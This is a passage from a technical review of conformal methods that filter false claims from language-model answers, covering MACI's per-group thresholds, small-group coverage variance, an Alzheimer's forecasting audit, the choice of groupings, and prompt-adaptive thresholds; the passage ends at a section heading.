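Noh and colleagues attribute the difference to the multivalid filter's stricter guarantee, which requires it to reach the target at each threshold as well as in each group. But the two filters may also have used different factuality scores. The researchers state that both used the same groups, data splits and error levels, but not whether both used the same scores. The results for their own filter match those from their main experiment, where it combined the stated confidence of three language models. In that experiment, the global-threshold filter used agreement scores and kept only 2% of the claims at the 80% target, even though its guarantee is weaker than the multivalid filter's.

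Different scores might not explain the whole gap either. On the medical questions, Noh and colleagues gave their filter and the global-threshold filter the same agreement scores. At an 80% target, their filter kept 58–71% of the claims, depending on the group, while the global-threshold filter kept 6–7%. Their filter judges the remaining claims together, whereas the global-threshold filter's conformity score depends on a single high-scoring false claim. The multivalid filter may have had the same weakness. Measuring how much the multivalid guarantee itself reduces the share of claims kept would require two filters that differ only in that guarantee.

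The three risk groups also do not overlap, so the comparison does not test whether a multivalid method protects overlapping groups, which is the main reason to use one.

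## A separate threshold for each group

When every question belongs to exactly one group, a filter can calibrate each group separately, without the joint methods that overlapping groups require. Noh and colleagues take this approach in multi-LLM adaptive conformal inference (MACI). MACI gives each group its own threshold, judges the claims in an answer together, and scores them with three language models. The separate thresholds provide the coverage guarantee, and the other two parts help the filter keep more claims. On medical answers with an 80% target, MACI kept 58% of the claims in the riskiest group, compared with 43% for the conditional conformal filter using the same scores.

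The method is least reliable for small groups, because a calibration set with few labelled answers can, by chance, give a threshold that is much too low.

### Calibrating one group at a time

The designer starts with a rule that assigns each question and its answer to a group. The rule can use any of the text but not the labels, because the claims in a new answer have none. For one grouping, Noh and colleagues computed a risk index from the wording alone and divided the answers into low, medium and high risk. Long answers, lists, numbers and absolute words such as "always" or "cure" raise the index, and phrases such as "according to" lower it.

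If a group has m calibration answers, its threshold is the r-th lowest conformity score in the group, where r = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉. The earlier proof works within the group because questions that are exchangeable overall are also exchangeable within a group if the same rule assigns all questions to groups. The new answer's conformity score is therefore among the r lowest in its group with probability r/(m+1), which is at least 1−α.

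### A missing correction

Noh and colleagues' printed algorithm differs slightly from their proof. The algorithm takes the ⌈m(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the group's m scores, while the proof uses the rank ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉. The table shows each rule's average coverage for a 90% target, assuming no ties.

| Calibration answers in the group | Rank in the proof | Coverage | Rank as printed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
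| 5 | 6 (deletes everything) | 100% | 5 | 83.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 9 | 81.8% |
| 62 | 57 | 90.5% | 56 | 88.9% |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 450 | 89.8% |

The omission would hardly matter in the paper's main tests, which used 1,500 calibration answers and three groups. But anyone who applies the algorithm as printed to a group of ten calibration answers will miss the target by eight percentage points.

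### A running product of scores

The filters described earlier compare each claim's score with the threshold separately. MACI instead sorts an answer's claims from the highest score to the lowest and multiplies the scores as it goes down the list. It keeps claims as long as the product stays at or above the threshold.

| Claim | Score | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
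| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.80, MACI keeps the first three claims. With a threshold of 0.90, it keeps two.

If each score were the exact probability that the claim is true, and errors were independent, the product would be the probability that all the claims kept so far are true. A threshold of 0.90 would then give 90% coverage without calibration. Real scores are not exact, so MACI calibrates the threshold on the products. If the scores are too optimistic, calibration raises the threshold above 0.90.

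Using the product keeps the claims in the same order but changes how many the filter keeps, because it accounts for the greater risk of an error in a longer answer. Suppose an answer has 20 claims that each score 0.95. A cutoff of 0.90 on single scores keeps all 20, although the chance that all of them are true is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, if errors are independent. A product threshold of 0.80 keeps only four, whose product is 0.81. It would also keep a claim that scores 0.82 if that were the only claim in the answer, whereas the single-score cutoff would delete it.

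An answer's conformity score is again the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. If claim 4 is the only false one, a threshold just above 0.50 is enough. If claim 3 is false, the threshold must exceed 0.84, so the filter also removes claim 4, even if claim 4 is true.

Stopping at a whole claim usually overshoots the target. With a threshold of 0.90, the two claims above have a 93% chance of both being true. MACI corrects this by randomly deciding whether to keep one more claim. Here it would keep the third claim a third of the time, which gives an average of 2/3 × 0.931 + 1/3 × 0.838 = 0.90. As with the randomised version of the conditional filter, the same answer could lose a claim on one run and keep it on the next.

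Noh and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying, since a product of many scores can become too small for a computer to store accurately. Their formula for this step multiplies 1 minus each score, starting from the lowest score. This is inconsistent with the main text unless "score" in the formula means the probability that a claim is false, a detail that matters for reproducing the method.

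### Three models score each claim

MACI uses Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 to rate every claim. Each model receives the original question, the claim and a scale on which 1 means certainly true, 0.4 to 0.6 means uncertain and 0 means demonstrably false. It reasons about the claim and then outputs a rating. The factuality score is a weighted average of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give a score of 0.70.

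Ideally, the weights would bring the scores as close as possible to the true probabilities, but nobody can observe those. Labels only record whether a claim is true or false, and Noh and colleagues warn that fitting scores directly to such labels makes them overconfident. They instead choose the weights as follows, separately for each group:

1. For a candidate set of weights, find the cutoff on single scores that lets a chosen share of the true claims pass.
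2. Measure the share of false claims in each answer that also pass, and average it over answers.
3. Pick the weights for which this average is lowest.

Like conditional boosting, this step needs labelled answers that are not used to set the threshold, so every group needs one set for this step and another for setting the threshold.

Averaging several models helps most when they make different mistakes. The three models often rejected different false claims from the medical questions. A simple average let through fewer false claims than a single model and had higher retention, and the weighted average improved both further.

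Noh and colleagues also prove a link between the accuracy of the scores and retention. Let V be the mean squared difference between the scores and the true probabilities. The gap between the retention the filter achieves and the retention it would achieve with perfect scores is at most

C × V^(β/(β+2))

Here C is a constant, and β describes how few claims have true probabilities close to the threshold. If β is 1, the exponent is 1/3, so the bound halves when V falls to an eighth of its value. The proof covers a fixed cutoff on single scores, not the calibrated running product. It therefore supports using better scores but doesn't establish how much MACI will gain from them.

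### What each part contributes

Noh and colleagues also ran MACI with the agreement scores that the older filters use, to separate the effect of the filtering rule from that of the better scores. The table shows coverage and then retention on MedLFQA, the medical benchmark, with an 80% target.

| Risk group | Global threshold | Conditional filter | MACI, same scores | MACI, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
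| Low | 84%, 7% | 83%, 68% | 82%, 70% | 79%, 78% |
| Medium | 83%, 6% | 81%, 66% | 81%, 71% | 79%, 70% |
| High | 73%, 6% | 78%, 43% | 81%, 58% | 80%, 64% |

In the high-risk group, most of MACI's advantage over the conditional filter came from its filtering rule. MACI kept 15 percentage points more than the conditional filter when both used the same scores, and using three models added another 6. In the medium-risk group, using three models added nothing.

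Noh and colleagues argue that the conditional filter's linear functions cannot easily capture groups built from complicated features of the text. But if the filter received the three group labels as features, it would also set a separate threshold for each group, so its 78% coverage in the high-risk group is not inherent to the method. Its lower retention is harder to fix this way, because its conformity score would still depend on the single highest-scoring false claim.

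Combining the scores seems to matter more than the exact formula used. When Noh and colleagues replaced the product with an average, retention at the 80% target fell from 78% to 75% in the low-risk group and from 64% to 60% in the high-risk group. It stayed at 70% in the medium-risk group. A power mean, which gives high scores more influence, did worse, with 54% retention in the high-risk group.

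They also tested showing the models all of an answer's claims at once, which lowered retention in the high-risk group from 64% to 60% and raised it in the medium-risk group from 70% to 74%. They take the similar results as support for treating claims as independent. The test shows that scoring claims separately loses little retention, but errors could still occur together with either scoring method.

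MACI is also faster than filters based on agreement, which must generate several extra answers per question. Scoring and calibration for 500 test biographies took about 10 minutes with MACI, compared with 27 for the conditional filter. This timing used only Llama-3.3-70B for scoring. Using three models would require more computation, though they can run at the same time.

### How coverage varies in small groups

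Each group needs at least nine calibration answers of its own for a 90% target, or 1/α − 1 in general. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes the same limit for image classifiers, where a class with too few examples gets an infinite threshold and the prediction set lists every possible label.

Nine calibration answers are enough for the guarantee to hold, but too few to set a dependable threshold. A threshold's *realised coverage* is the share of all future answers in the group that it would protect. The guarantee applies only to the average of this share over possible calibration sets.

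We can work out how much it varies. Let F(s) be the share of the group's future answers with a conformity score at or below s, so that a threshold of s has a realised coverage of F(s). If the scores are independent and have no ties, F turns each calibration score into a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is then the r-th lowest of m such numbers. This quantity follows a known distribution, Beta(r, m+1−r), with

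mean = r / (m+1)

variance = r(m+1−r) / ((m+1)²(m+2))

With 62 calibration answers and a 90% target, r is 57. The variance is 57 × 6 / (63² × 64) = 0.00135, so the standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points. With 500 answers, r is 451 and the standard deviation is 1.3 points.

| Calibration answers in the group | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that realised coverage is below 85% |
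|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 30 | 90.3% | 5.2 points | 15% |
| 62 | 90.5% | 3.7 points | 8% |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | Under 0.1% |

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) report in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 answers, coverage would fall below 80% about 4% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if scores tie, as agreement scores often do, coverage tends to be at least as high as the Beta distribution implies. With m answers, the standard deviation of coverage is approximately √(α(1−α)/(m+2)), so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

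*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration examples, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. With separate thresholds, each group needs that many, so 24 groups would need about 24,000 labelled answers. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human labels, and at that rate 24,000 answers would cost about $96,000 to label.

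A designer with less data can accept a stricter threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes guarantees about the one calibrated predictor that people will use, instead of the average over many. The guarantees are meant for engineering models, such as those that predict structural failure in aircraft parts for which there is little data.

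Under the Beta distribution, a claim filter calibrated on 62 answers has a 40% chance of realised coverage below 90% if it uses the usual threshold, the 57th score. Using the 60th score cuts that chance to about 5% but raises average coverage to 95%, so the filter deletes more claims. Being at least 90% sure of reaching 90% coverage takes at least 22 answers instead of nine, and with only 22, the threshold must be the highest conformity score in the group.

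### Twenty-four groups and eight clusters

Noh and colleagues tested MACI on 24 small groups of answers, divided by their level on the risk index. Over 100 runs, each group's coverage averaged close to the target but varied widely from run to run. If they again used 1,500 calibration answers, each group had about 62 on average, which implies the standard deviation of 3.7 points calculated above.

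Measurement error adds to this variation. If 500 test answers were spread over 24 groups, each group would have about 21. If coverage were 90%, chance alone would typically move a group's measured rate by 6 or 7 percentage points. A designer could not identify the failing groups from a single test of this size.

Their remedy, adapted from work by Gao, Gilbert and Han, is to merge groups with similar distributions of conformity scores. They sorted the 24 groups into eight clusters and gave each cluster one threshold. A cluster would have about 188 calibration answers on average, which lowers the standard deviation to about 2.1 points. Coverage and retention became more stable, but some groups no longer averaged the target coverage because their scores differed from those of the rest of their cluster.

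Using a cluster's threshold lowers a group's guaranteed coverage from 1−α to 1−α−ε, where ε is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of the group's answers and the share of the cluster's answers that a threshold would protect. For example, if a threshold protects 90% of a cluster but only 84% of one group in it, ε is at least 0.06, and the guarantee for that group is at most 84%. Estimating ε requires data from the group itself, which the designer lacks.

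*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) applies clustering to classifiers and proves a similar result. Coverage holds for each cluster, but it extends to each class only if the clustering correctly groups classes with matching scores. Classes too small to assign to a cluster receive a threshold calibrated on all the data, which is the global threshold that separate calibration was meant to replace.

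### Rare subgroups in Alzheimer's predictions

An audit of medical forecasts shows that separate thresholds can work badly for rare groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict test results 12, 24 and 48 months ahead for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The data came from two studies, with 400 and 658 participants. Conformal calibration puts a band around each prediction, and coverage is the share of visits at which every measured result falls within its band.

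Before looking at coverage, the researchers chose one subgroup to check for each of nine attributes, including genetic risk, age, education and severity of symptoms. They usually chose the subgroup at highest risk. The table shows four of these subgroups from the smaller study, with a 95% target.

| Subgroup | One threshold for everyone | Separate thresholds | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the risk gene APOE4 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
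| Low score on a cognitive test (MMSE below 24) | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Severe symptoms (CDR-SB above 4) | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 94.5% | 76.4% | 94.5% |

Each row is based on 40 to 55 visits, so the figures are imprecise. Even so, separate thresholds did far worse than a single one in all four subgroups. Across both studies, two forecasting models and two targets, at least one of the standard methods failed in 57 of 68 cases. The abstract attributes all 57 failures to using a single threshold, but the paper's breakdown shows failure rates of 44% for a single threshold and 71% for separate ones.

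These results do not contradict the proof. The standard rule sets an infinitely wide band when a group has fewer than 19 calibration patients, the minimum for a 95% target. Zhong and colleagues considered such a band useless to a doctor, so they used the largest score in the group instead. This lowers average coverage to n/(n+1) for a group of n patients, which is 80% for four patients and 50% for one. Measured coverage closely followed this formula across 1,346 small groups.

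A claim filter could fail in the same way. If a rare disease has only five calibration questions, the filter's designer may use the highest conformity score as the threshold to avoid returning empty answers. The filter would then appear to have a 90% guarantee, but its average coverage would be 5/6, or 83%. MACI's printed algorithm has this effect in any group with fewer than nine answers.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish this problem of rarity from the problem that separate thresholds solve, which is that a single threshold fails a group whose errors are larger than average, however much data there is. On clinical attributes such as severity and genetic risk, the single threshold's coverage was 6.1 points below target on average. On sex, age, education and race, the average shortfall was zero, but only because groups above target offset groups below it, and coverage for people aged 80 and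 over was still about 5 points short.

Their repair keeps the separate thresholds and adds two steps:

- **Pooling.** They divided the participants into ten parts and trained the model ten times, so that every participant received a prediction from a model that had not seen their data. This let them calibrate on nearly all participants and raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and time point from about 17 to 78.
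- **A floor.** If a group's threshold is lower than the global one, they use the global one.

Most of the improvement came from pooling. For people with severe symptoms, it raised coverage from 72.5% to 95.0% but made the bands about twice as wide. It also lowers the worst-case guarantee from 95% to roughly 90%. The conditional method of Gibbs and colleagues, given the group labels and the same pooled data, reached almost the same coverage but often produced wider bands for the clinical subgroups.

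Pooling would help a claim filter less, because the filter does not train the language model and can already use most of its labelled answers for calibration. Pooling could still make the answers that MACI sets aside for choosing weights available for calibration. The floor is easy to add, but it would remove the lower thresholds that let groups with reliable answers keep more claims.

Neither step was enough for carriers of APOE4 who also had severe symptoms. A single threshold with a 90% target covered only 64% of their visits. With a 95% target and every repair applied, coverage reached about 91%. Even after pooling, the group had only about 12 patients for calibration, fewer than the 19 that a 95% guarantee requires.

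## Question intent, page views and academic field compared

Separate thresholds protect only the groups a designer names, and some groupings hide a filter's failures. In their main experiment, Noh and colleagues ran the global-threshold filter on medical questions with an 80% coverage target. Coverage was between 79% and 81% in every group when they grouped the answers by what the user wanted to know, but it was 84%, 83% and 73% when they grouped the same answers by a risk index based on wording.

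### Three datasets and four groupings

The experiment used 2,000 answers from each of three datasets. The medical answers and biographies came from Cherian and colleagues' data.

| Dataset | Claims | Claims per answer | Who labelled the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedLFQA) | 33,833 | 17 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, using reference answers |
| Biographies | 53,804 | 27 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, using Wikipedia |
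| ExpertQA | 11,538 | 6 | Experts in the field |

The third dataset comes from *ExpertQA* (2023), in which 524 experts in 32 fields wrote 2,177 questions based on their own work. The questions had to be technical and hard to answer from a single web page, and at least two of each expert's five had to describe a practical scenario. The same experts then checked the claims in answers from several AI systems, so this dataset probably has the most reliable labels of the three.

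For each dataset, Noh and colleagues used 1,500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. They grouped the answers in four ways:

- **Intent (medical questions).** Keywords sort the questions into those seeking information ("what is", "symptom"), interpretation ("what does it mean", "should I worry") or action ("can I take", "how to").
- **Page views (biographies).** People have low, medium or high numbers of Wikipedia views.
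- **Field (ExpertQA).** One group covers biology and medicine, including chemistry and psychology. Another covers engineering, physics and astronomy. The third contains everything else, including law.
- **Risk index (all three datasets).** This is the index of an answer's length and wording described earlier.

Keywords are a crude guide to intent. "Should I worry" contains "should I", which is one of the phrases for action questions. The earlier question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" matches none of the example phrases, so a system would need a default group for it.

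### Coverage at an 80% target

The table shows the global-threshold filter's coverage in each group.

| Dataset | Grouping | Coverage | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Intent | Information 81%, interpretation 80%, action 79% | 2 points |
| Medical questions | Risk index | Low 84%, medium 83%, high 73% | 11 points |
| Biographies | Page views | Low 74%, medium 84%, high 85% | 11 points |
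| Biographies | Risk index | Low 81%, medium 81%, high 81% | None |
| ExpertQA | Field | Biology and medicine 92%, technology and science 91%, other 90% | 2 points |
| ExpertQA | Risk index | Low 95%, medium 91%, high 87% | 8 points |

If each group contains a third of the 2,000 answers, chance would typically move its measured coverage by about 1.5 percentage points. The two-point gaps could therefore be due to chance, but the 8- and 11-point gaps are too large for that.

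No grouping reveals uneven coverage in every dataset. Noh and colleagues write that uneven coverage is particularly evident for the risk groups in all three datasets, but at this target the risk index shows no gap for biographies. This may be because biographies of famous people are longer and contain more dates, which raises the index, while their individual claims are more reliable.

### Error rates do not predict the gaps

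Error rates before filtering are a poor guide to coverage afterwards, so a designer can't rely on them to choose groups. The uncalibrated SelfCheckGPT cutoff mentioned earlier kept at least 95% of claims in every group below, so its results show roughly how many answers had no false claims before filtering.

| Group | No false claims, almost unfiltered | Coverage with the global threshold |
|---|---|---|
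| Information questions | 49% | 81% |
| Interpretation questions | 54% | 80% |
| Action questions | 64% | 79% |
| Low page views | 11% | 74% |
| Medium page views | 13% | 84% |
| High page views | 11% | 85% |

Before filtering, answers to action questions were 15 points less likely to contain a false claim than answers to information questions, but filtering erased this difference. The share of answers with a false claim fell from about 51% to 19% for information questions and from 36% to 21% for action questions. Roughly 37% of the flawed information answers therefore still contained a false claim after filtering, compared with about 58% of the flawed action answers. False claims in answers to action questions must have received high scores more often.

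Page views show the opposite pattern. Nearly all the biographies in every page-view group contained a false claim, yet coverage after filtering differed by 11 points between groups. The groups could still differ in how many false claims each biography contained or how highly those claims scored.

The gap between groups also depends on the scoring method. Noh and colleagues tried another uncalibrated filter, which compares individual facts across repeated answers. It left 42% of the biographies in the low-view group free of false claims, but only 26% in the high-view group. It also kept a smaller share of the claims in the low-view group (69%) than in the high-view group (82%). Because a gap is specific to the group, score and threshold used, a designer who changes the score has to measure it again.

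### Why the global filter kept so little

The next table shows coverage and then retention for each dataset as a whole. The last column is for MACI, Noh and colleagues' filter.

| Dataset | Target | Global threshold | Conditional filter | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 80%, 6% | 81%, 56% | 80%, 71% |
| | 90% | 90%, 2% | 90%, 31% | 90%, 50% |
| | 95% | 95%, 1% | 95%, 18% | 95%, 30% |
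| Biographies | 80% | 81%, 2% | 79%, 19% | 81%, 43% |
| | 90% | 90%, 1% | 89%, 11% | 90%, 25% |
| | 95% | 95%, 1% | 93%, 6% | 95%, 13% |
| ExpertQA | 80% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 18% | 80%, 45% |
| | 90% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |
| | 95% | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 95%, 10% |

MACI's 15% retention on ExpertQA is doubtful, because the paper gives 21% or 22% for each of the three fields.

At the 80% target, the global threshold kept 6% of medical claims and 2% of biographical ones, which is about half a claim per biography. Mohri and Hashimoto kept around half of the claims in their set of biographies at the same target.

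Tied scores are one possible explanation. Agreement scores often tie, so many claims, both true and false, can share the highest score. A threshold must keep or delete all of them together unless something breaks the tie. Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties with GPT-4's stated confidence, then with a little random noise. A filter that used noise alone would choose among the top-scoring claims at random.

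We can check this by calculating how many claims a random filter would keep. In FActScore, 58% of ChatGPT's biographical claims had support. At that rate, a biography with 27 claims would contain about 11 false ones. If a filter keeps each claim with 2% probability, the chance that it removes all 11 is 0.98¹¹, or 80%. So a filter that ignored the scores would meet an 80% target by keeping 2% of claims, the same share that the global-threshold filter kept.

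The match suggests that the scores did little to separate the highest-ranked true claims from the highest-ranked false ones, but it doesn't prove that ties were the reason. Labelling errors could have a similar effect, since a true claim wrongly labelled false would often score highly. Large unbroken ties would have made coverage overshoot some targets, but coverage stayed close to all three, so if ties were the cause, they must have been broken almost at random.

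The conditional filter also used agreement scores but kept far more text. This is less impressive than it looks, because coverage counts a biography with 11 false claims as a single failure, so a filter can keep more text by leaving a few biographies whole than by keeping a claim or two from many. About 88% of the biographies contained a false claim, so keeping a random 23% of them whole and deleting the rest would make about 20% of all the biographies fail (0.88 × 0.23). The table compares this random rule with the two filters.

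| Target | Claims kept by coin flip | Conditional filter | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| 90% | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| 95% | 6% | 6% | 13% |

On biographies, the conditional filter kept no more text than the coin flip would, while MACI kept about twice as much as the coin flip. Retention does not measure accuracy, so the text the conditional filter kept may still have been more accurate. On medical questions, the conditional filter kept 56% at the 80% target, compared with about 45% for a coin flip.

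### The page-view gap at stricter targets

The gap between biographies with low and high page views shrinks as the target rises. The last two columns show what the random filter described above would produce if the biographies contained 15 false claims in the low-view group and 8 in the high-view group. These numbers are chosen to match the results at the 80% target.

| Target | Coverage, low views | Coverage, high views | Random filter, low | Random filter, high |
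|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% | 86% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

The random filter keeps 2%, 1% and 0.5% of claims at the three targets. At the two stricter targets, its results are within about a percentage point of the measured ones. A difference in the number of false claims is therefore enough to explain why the gap exists and why it shrinks, even if the scores work just as well for little-known people.

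A smaller gap at a strict target does not necessarily benefit readers. At the 95% target, the filter kept about 1% of claims, or roughly one claim for every four biographies. Most biographies must therefore have been empty, and an empty biography counts as passing regardless of its subject.

### A gap that the conditional filter created

The conditional filter is meant to protect groups, but on medical intent it did worse than the global threshold. The table shows its coverage.

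| Target | Information | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| 90% | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| 95% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

At the 80% target, the gap was nine points, compared with two for the global threshold. Overall coverage was 81%, which implies that about two-fifths of the questions sought information, so the shortfall affected a large group.

The filter guarantees coverage only for groups that its features can express. Suppose its only feature is whether an answer is short or long, and 400 of 500 short answers pass, which meets the 80% target. If 300 of the short answers are to information questions and 200 are to other questions, the filter could pass 225 of the first group (75%) and 175 of the second (88%). Short answers to information questions would then miss the target by five points.

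A global threshold has no such guarantee either, but it is the same for every answer. The conditional filter lowers the threshold for answers whose features suggest they are safe. If those features make answers to information questions look safer than they are, the filter keeps too many of their false claims.

The biography results fit this explanation. Cherian and colleagues built their biography filter around page views. In Noh and colleagues' test, the conditional filter had 79% coverage for low page views and 81% for high ones, compared with 74% and 85% for the global threshold.

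As with the risk groups, Noh and colleagues could have given the conditional filter the three intent groups as features. Its randomised version would then guarantee exactly 80% coverage in each group. MACI had 79% or 80% coverage in all three, but it received the group labels. The conditional filter may not have received them, since the code released with the paper, MLAI-Yonsei's *MACI*, includes a direct copy of Cherian and colleagues' filter.

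Cherian and colleagues warn that including many features can slow the calculation and reduce the number of claims kept, so adding every grouping of interest is not a complete solution.

### ExpertQA's constant coverage

On ExpertQA, the global threshold's coverage was 91% and its retention 13% at all three targets, which suggests that the filter used essentially the same threshold each time. The conditional filter's coverage also stayed the same, at 85%. With 1,500 calibration answers and a 95% target, chance would typically move coverage by less than a percentage point, so it cannot explain the global threshold's four-point shortfall or the conditional filter's ten-point shortfall.

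Ties can explain part of this. Suppose that 70% of calibration answers have a conformity score below some value, 21% have exactly that value and 9% have a higher one. The threshold then falls on the tied value whether the target is 80% or 90%. If the filter deletes claims that score exactly at the threshold, coverage is 91% in both cases.

A 95% target should then push the threshold into the top 9% of scores and raise coverage to at least 95%. That didn't happen, so something else must have stopped the threshold from rising. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof requires the strictest threshold to delete every claim. If the strictest available threshold instead kept the top-scoring claims, any answer with a false claim among them would fail at every target.

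MACI, which used different scores, reached 80%, 90% and 95% on the same answers, so the problem probably lies in the agreement scores or how the filters handled them. Adding noise to the scores and allowing a threshold above the highest score would test this directly. Noh and colleagues compared the filters with identical scores only on medical questions, and the instructions with their code cover only the medical and biography data.

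Until someone runs such a test, the ExpertQA results provide little evidence of how a working global threshold would perform across fields. The threshold used was much stricter than an 80% target requires, which could have hidden a gap. Even so, the failure rate was 13% in the high-risk group and 5% in the low-risk group.

### What makes a useful group

The filter must assign a new answer to its group before anyone has checked the claims. Intent depends only on the question, so it is always available. Page views require the system to match a name to the right Wikipedia page, which is difficult when people share a name and impossible for people without a page. ExpertQA's fields came with the dataset, but a public chatbot would have to ask users for the field or guess it.

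The risk index also uses the wording of the answer. This is allowed because the answer exists before filtering, but it makes the groups unstable. If a newer model wrote shorter answers, many of them would move into the low-risk group. The same would happen if a model often used phrases such as "research shows", which lower the index even when the research is invented.

Groups must also be large enough. Calibrating a group for a 90% target takes nine answers, but finding out whether it needs protection takes far more. A designer needs about 500 tested answers in each of two groups to distinguish a five-point gap between them from noise. ExpertQA's 32 fields would have had an average of 63 answers each in this experiment. Merging them into three groups solves that problem but puts law in with every other leftover field, so coverage for legal questions could be much lower than 90% even if the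 merged group reaches that target.

A grouping should separate answers whose false claims are likely to survive the filter from those whose false claims are not. The better way to check this is to apply the global threshold to some labelled answers and compare how often the filter fails in each group. Comparing error rates before filtering can mislead, as the intent results show.

Finally, the groups should mean something to the people who use the system. Readers can understand a warning that answers about little-known people are less reliable, but they would learn very little from the label "medium risk by wording". This is a drawback of the risk index, even though grouping the medical answers by it revealed a failure that grouping them by intent did not.

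A meaningful group may need its own threshold even without a gap. Wrong advice about whether to take a medicine can do more harm than a wrong definition, so a clinic might want 95% coverage for action questions and accept 80% for the rest. Cherian and colleagues suggest varying the error level in this way for high-stakes questions. However, with MACI, raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced retention for action questions from 73% to 33%.

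### Who chooses the groups, and when

The researchers chose the groups in these experiments. In a real medical service, doctors and patients should help choose them, because they know more than the designer about which mistakes cause harm and who is likely to be overlooked. The designer can then judge which groups have enough data. If a group is too small, the service can at least tell users that it has no separate guarantee for that group.

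A designer needs to choose the groups before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards lets them make the same filter look fair or unfair. Using real measurements of the same answers, they could report only the intent groups and say that the global threshold treats all medical questions alike, or report only the risk groups and show a seven-point shortfall.

Searching for the worst group can also mislead, because some groups will have low measured coverage by chance. Suppose a designer has one test set of 500 answers and tries 20 irrelevant ways of dividing it into thirds. If true coverage is 80% in every group, chance typically moves each group's measured coverage by about three points, and the worst of the 60 groups would measure around 73%. That is as low as the high-risk medical group's coverage, although Noh and colleagues' figure is far less likely to be due to chance because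 it draws on all 2,000 answers and only a few groupings.

Trying many grouping rules on the calibration set and keeping the one with the most favourable thresholds undermines the coverage guarantee, as does choosing an error level on that set.

A designer can still search for unexpected failures by using one set of labelled answers to find groups and a fresh set to calibrate their thresholds. With 2,000 labelled answers, setting aside 500 for the search would leave 1,500 for calibration. But a search of 500 answers divided into three groups could easily miss gaps smaller than about nine points.

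## Thresholds learned from the prompt instead of named groups

A designer who cannot say in advance which groups need protection can train a small model to predict, from the prompt alone, how strict the filter should be. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this idea on eight kinds of subject in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026).

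They calibrated one global threshold on answers about inventions and landmarks together. Coverage met the target for the two categories combined, but was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. When they paired inventions with biographies, coverage was too low for biographies. Their *adaptive filter* brought both categories close to the target without receiving the category labels. Its guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts, so its coverage for any one category depends on how good its predictions are.

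### Scores that measure uncertainty

The adaptive filter scores claims using the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words, which is why the experiments used open models. Unlike the factuality scores in earlier sections, these scores measure uncertainty, so a higher score is worse. The filter deletes claims that score above the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

An answer's conformity score is now the highest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. The score depends on the false claim with the lowest uncertainty. To remove every false claim from 80% of answers, the threshold must be near the 20th percentile of the conformity scores, so that about 80% of the scores are above it.

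Two slips in the paper could confuse readers on this point. The formulas in one version use the 80th percentile, which would suit confidence scores but would leave false claims in most answers here. The measured coverage suggests that the experiments used the correct end of the scale. Filtering out too few items leads to under-coverage and filtering out too many leads to over-coverage, but Rubashevskii and colleagues write the reverse in their abstract.

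### From a prompt to a threshold

Three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) each wrote 2,400 answers, 300 in each category. GPT-4o labelled the claims. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the answers to training, 40% to calibration and 30% to testing. The method works as follows with an 80% target.

1. Convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings, and compress it to 32 numbers.
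2. On the training answers, fit a small neural network that predicts the 20th percentile of the conformity score from those 32 numbers, using the pinball loss.
3. On the calibration answers, divide each conformity score by the network's prediction for that prompt.
4. Sort the resulting ratios and choose a cutoff that about 80% of them reach or exceed. With 960 calibration answers, this is the 192nd lowest ratio.
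5. For a new prompt, multiply the cutoff by the network's prediction. The result is the threshold for that answer.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.9 and the network makes these invented predictions for two prompts.

| | Prompt about a landmark | Prompt about an invention |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 20th percentile | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Threshold (prediction × 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| A claim with an uncertainty of 0.25 | Deleted | Kept |

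If the predictions were perfect, the cutoff would be about 1. A cutoff of 0.9 means the predictions were slightly too lenient overall, so calibration lowers every threshold by 10%. Because calibration applies the same correction to both prompts, it cannot fix a network whose predictions are too lenient for landmarks and too strict for inventions.

Dividing by the prediction works only if the prediction is positive. Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) developed the general method for predicting numerical quantities in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*. They also allow subtracting the prediction.

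### Coverage in eight categories

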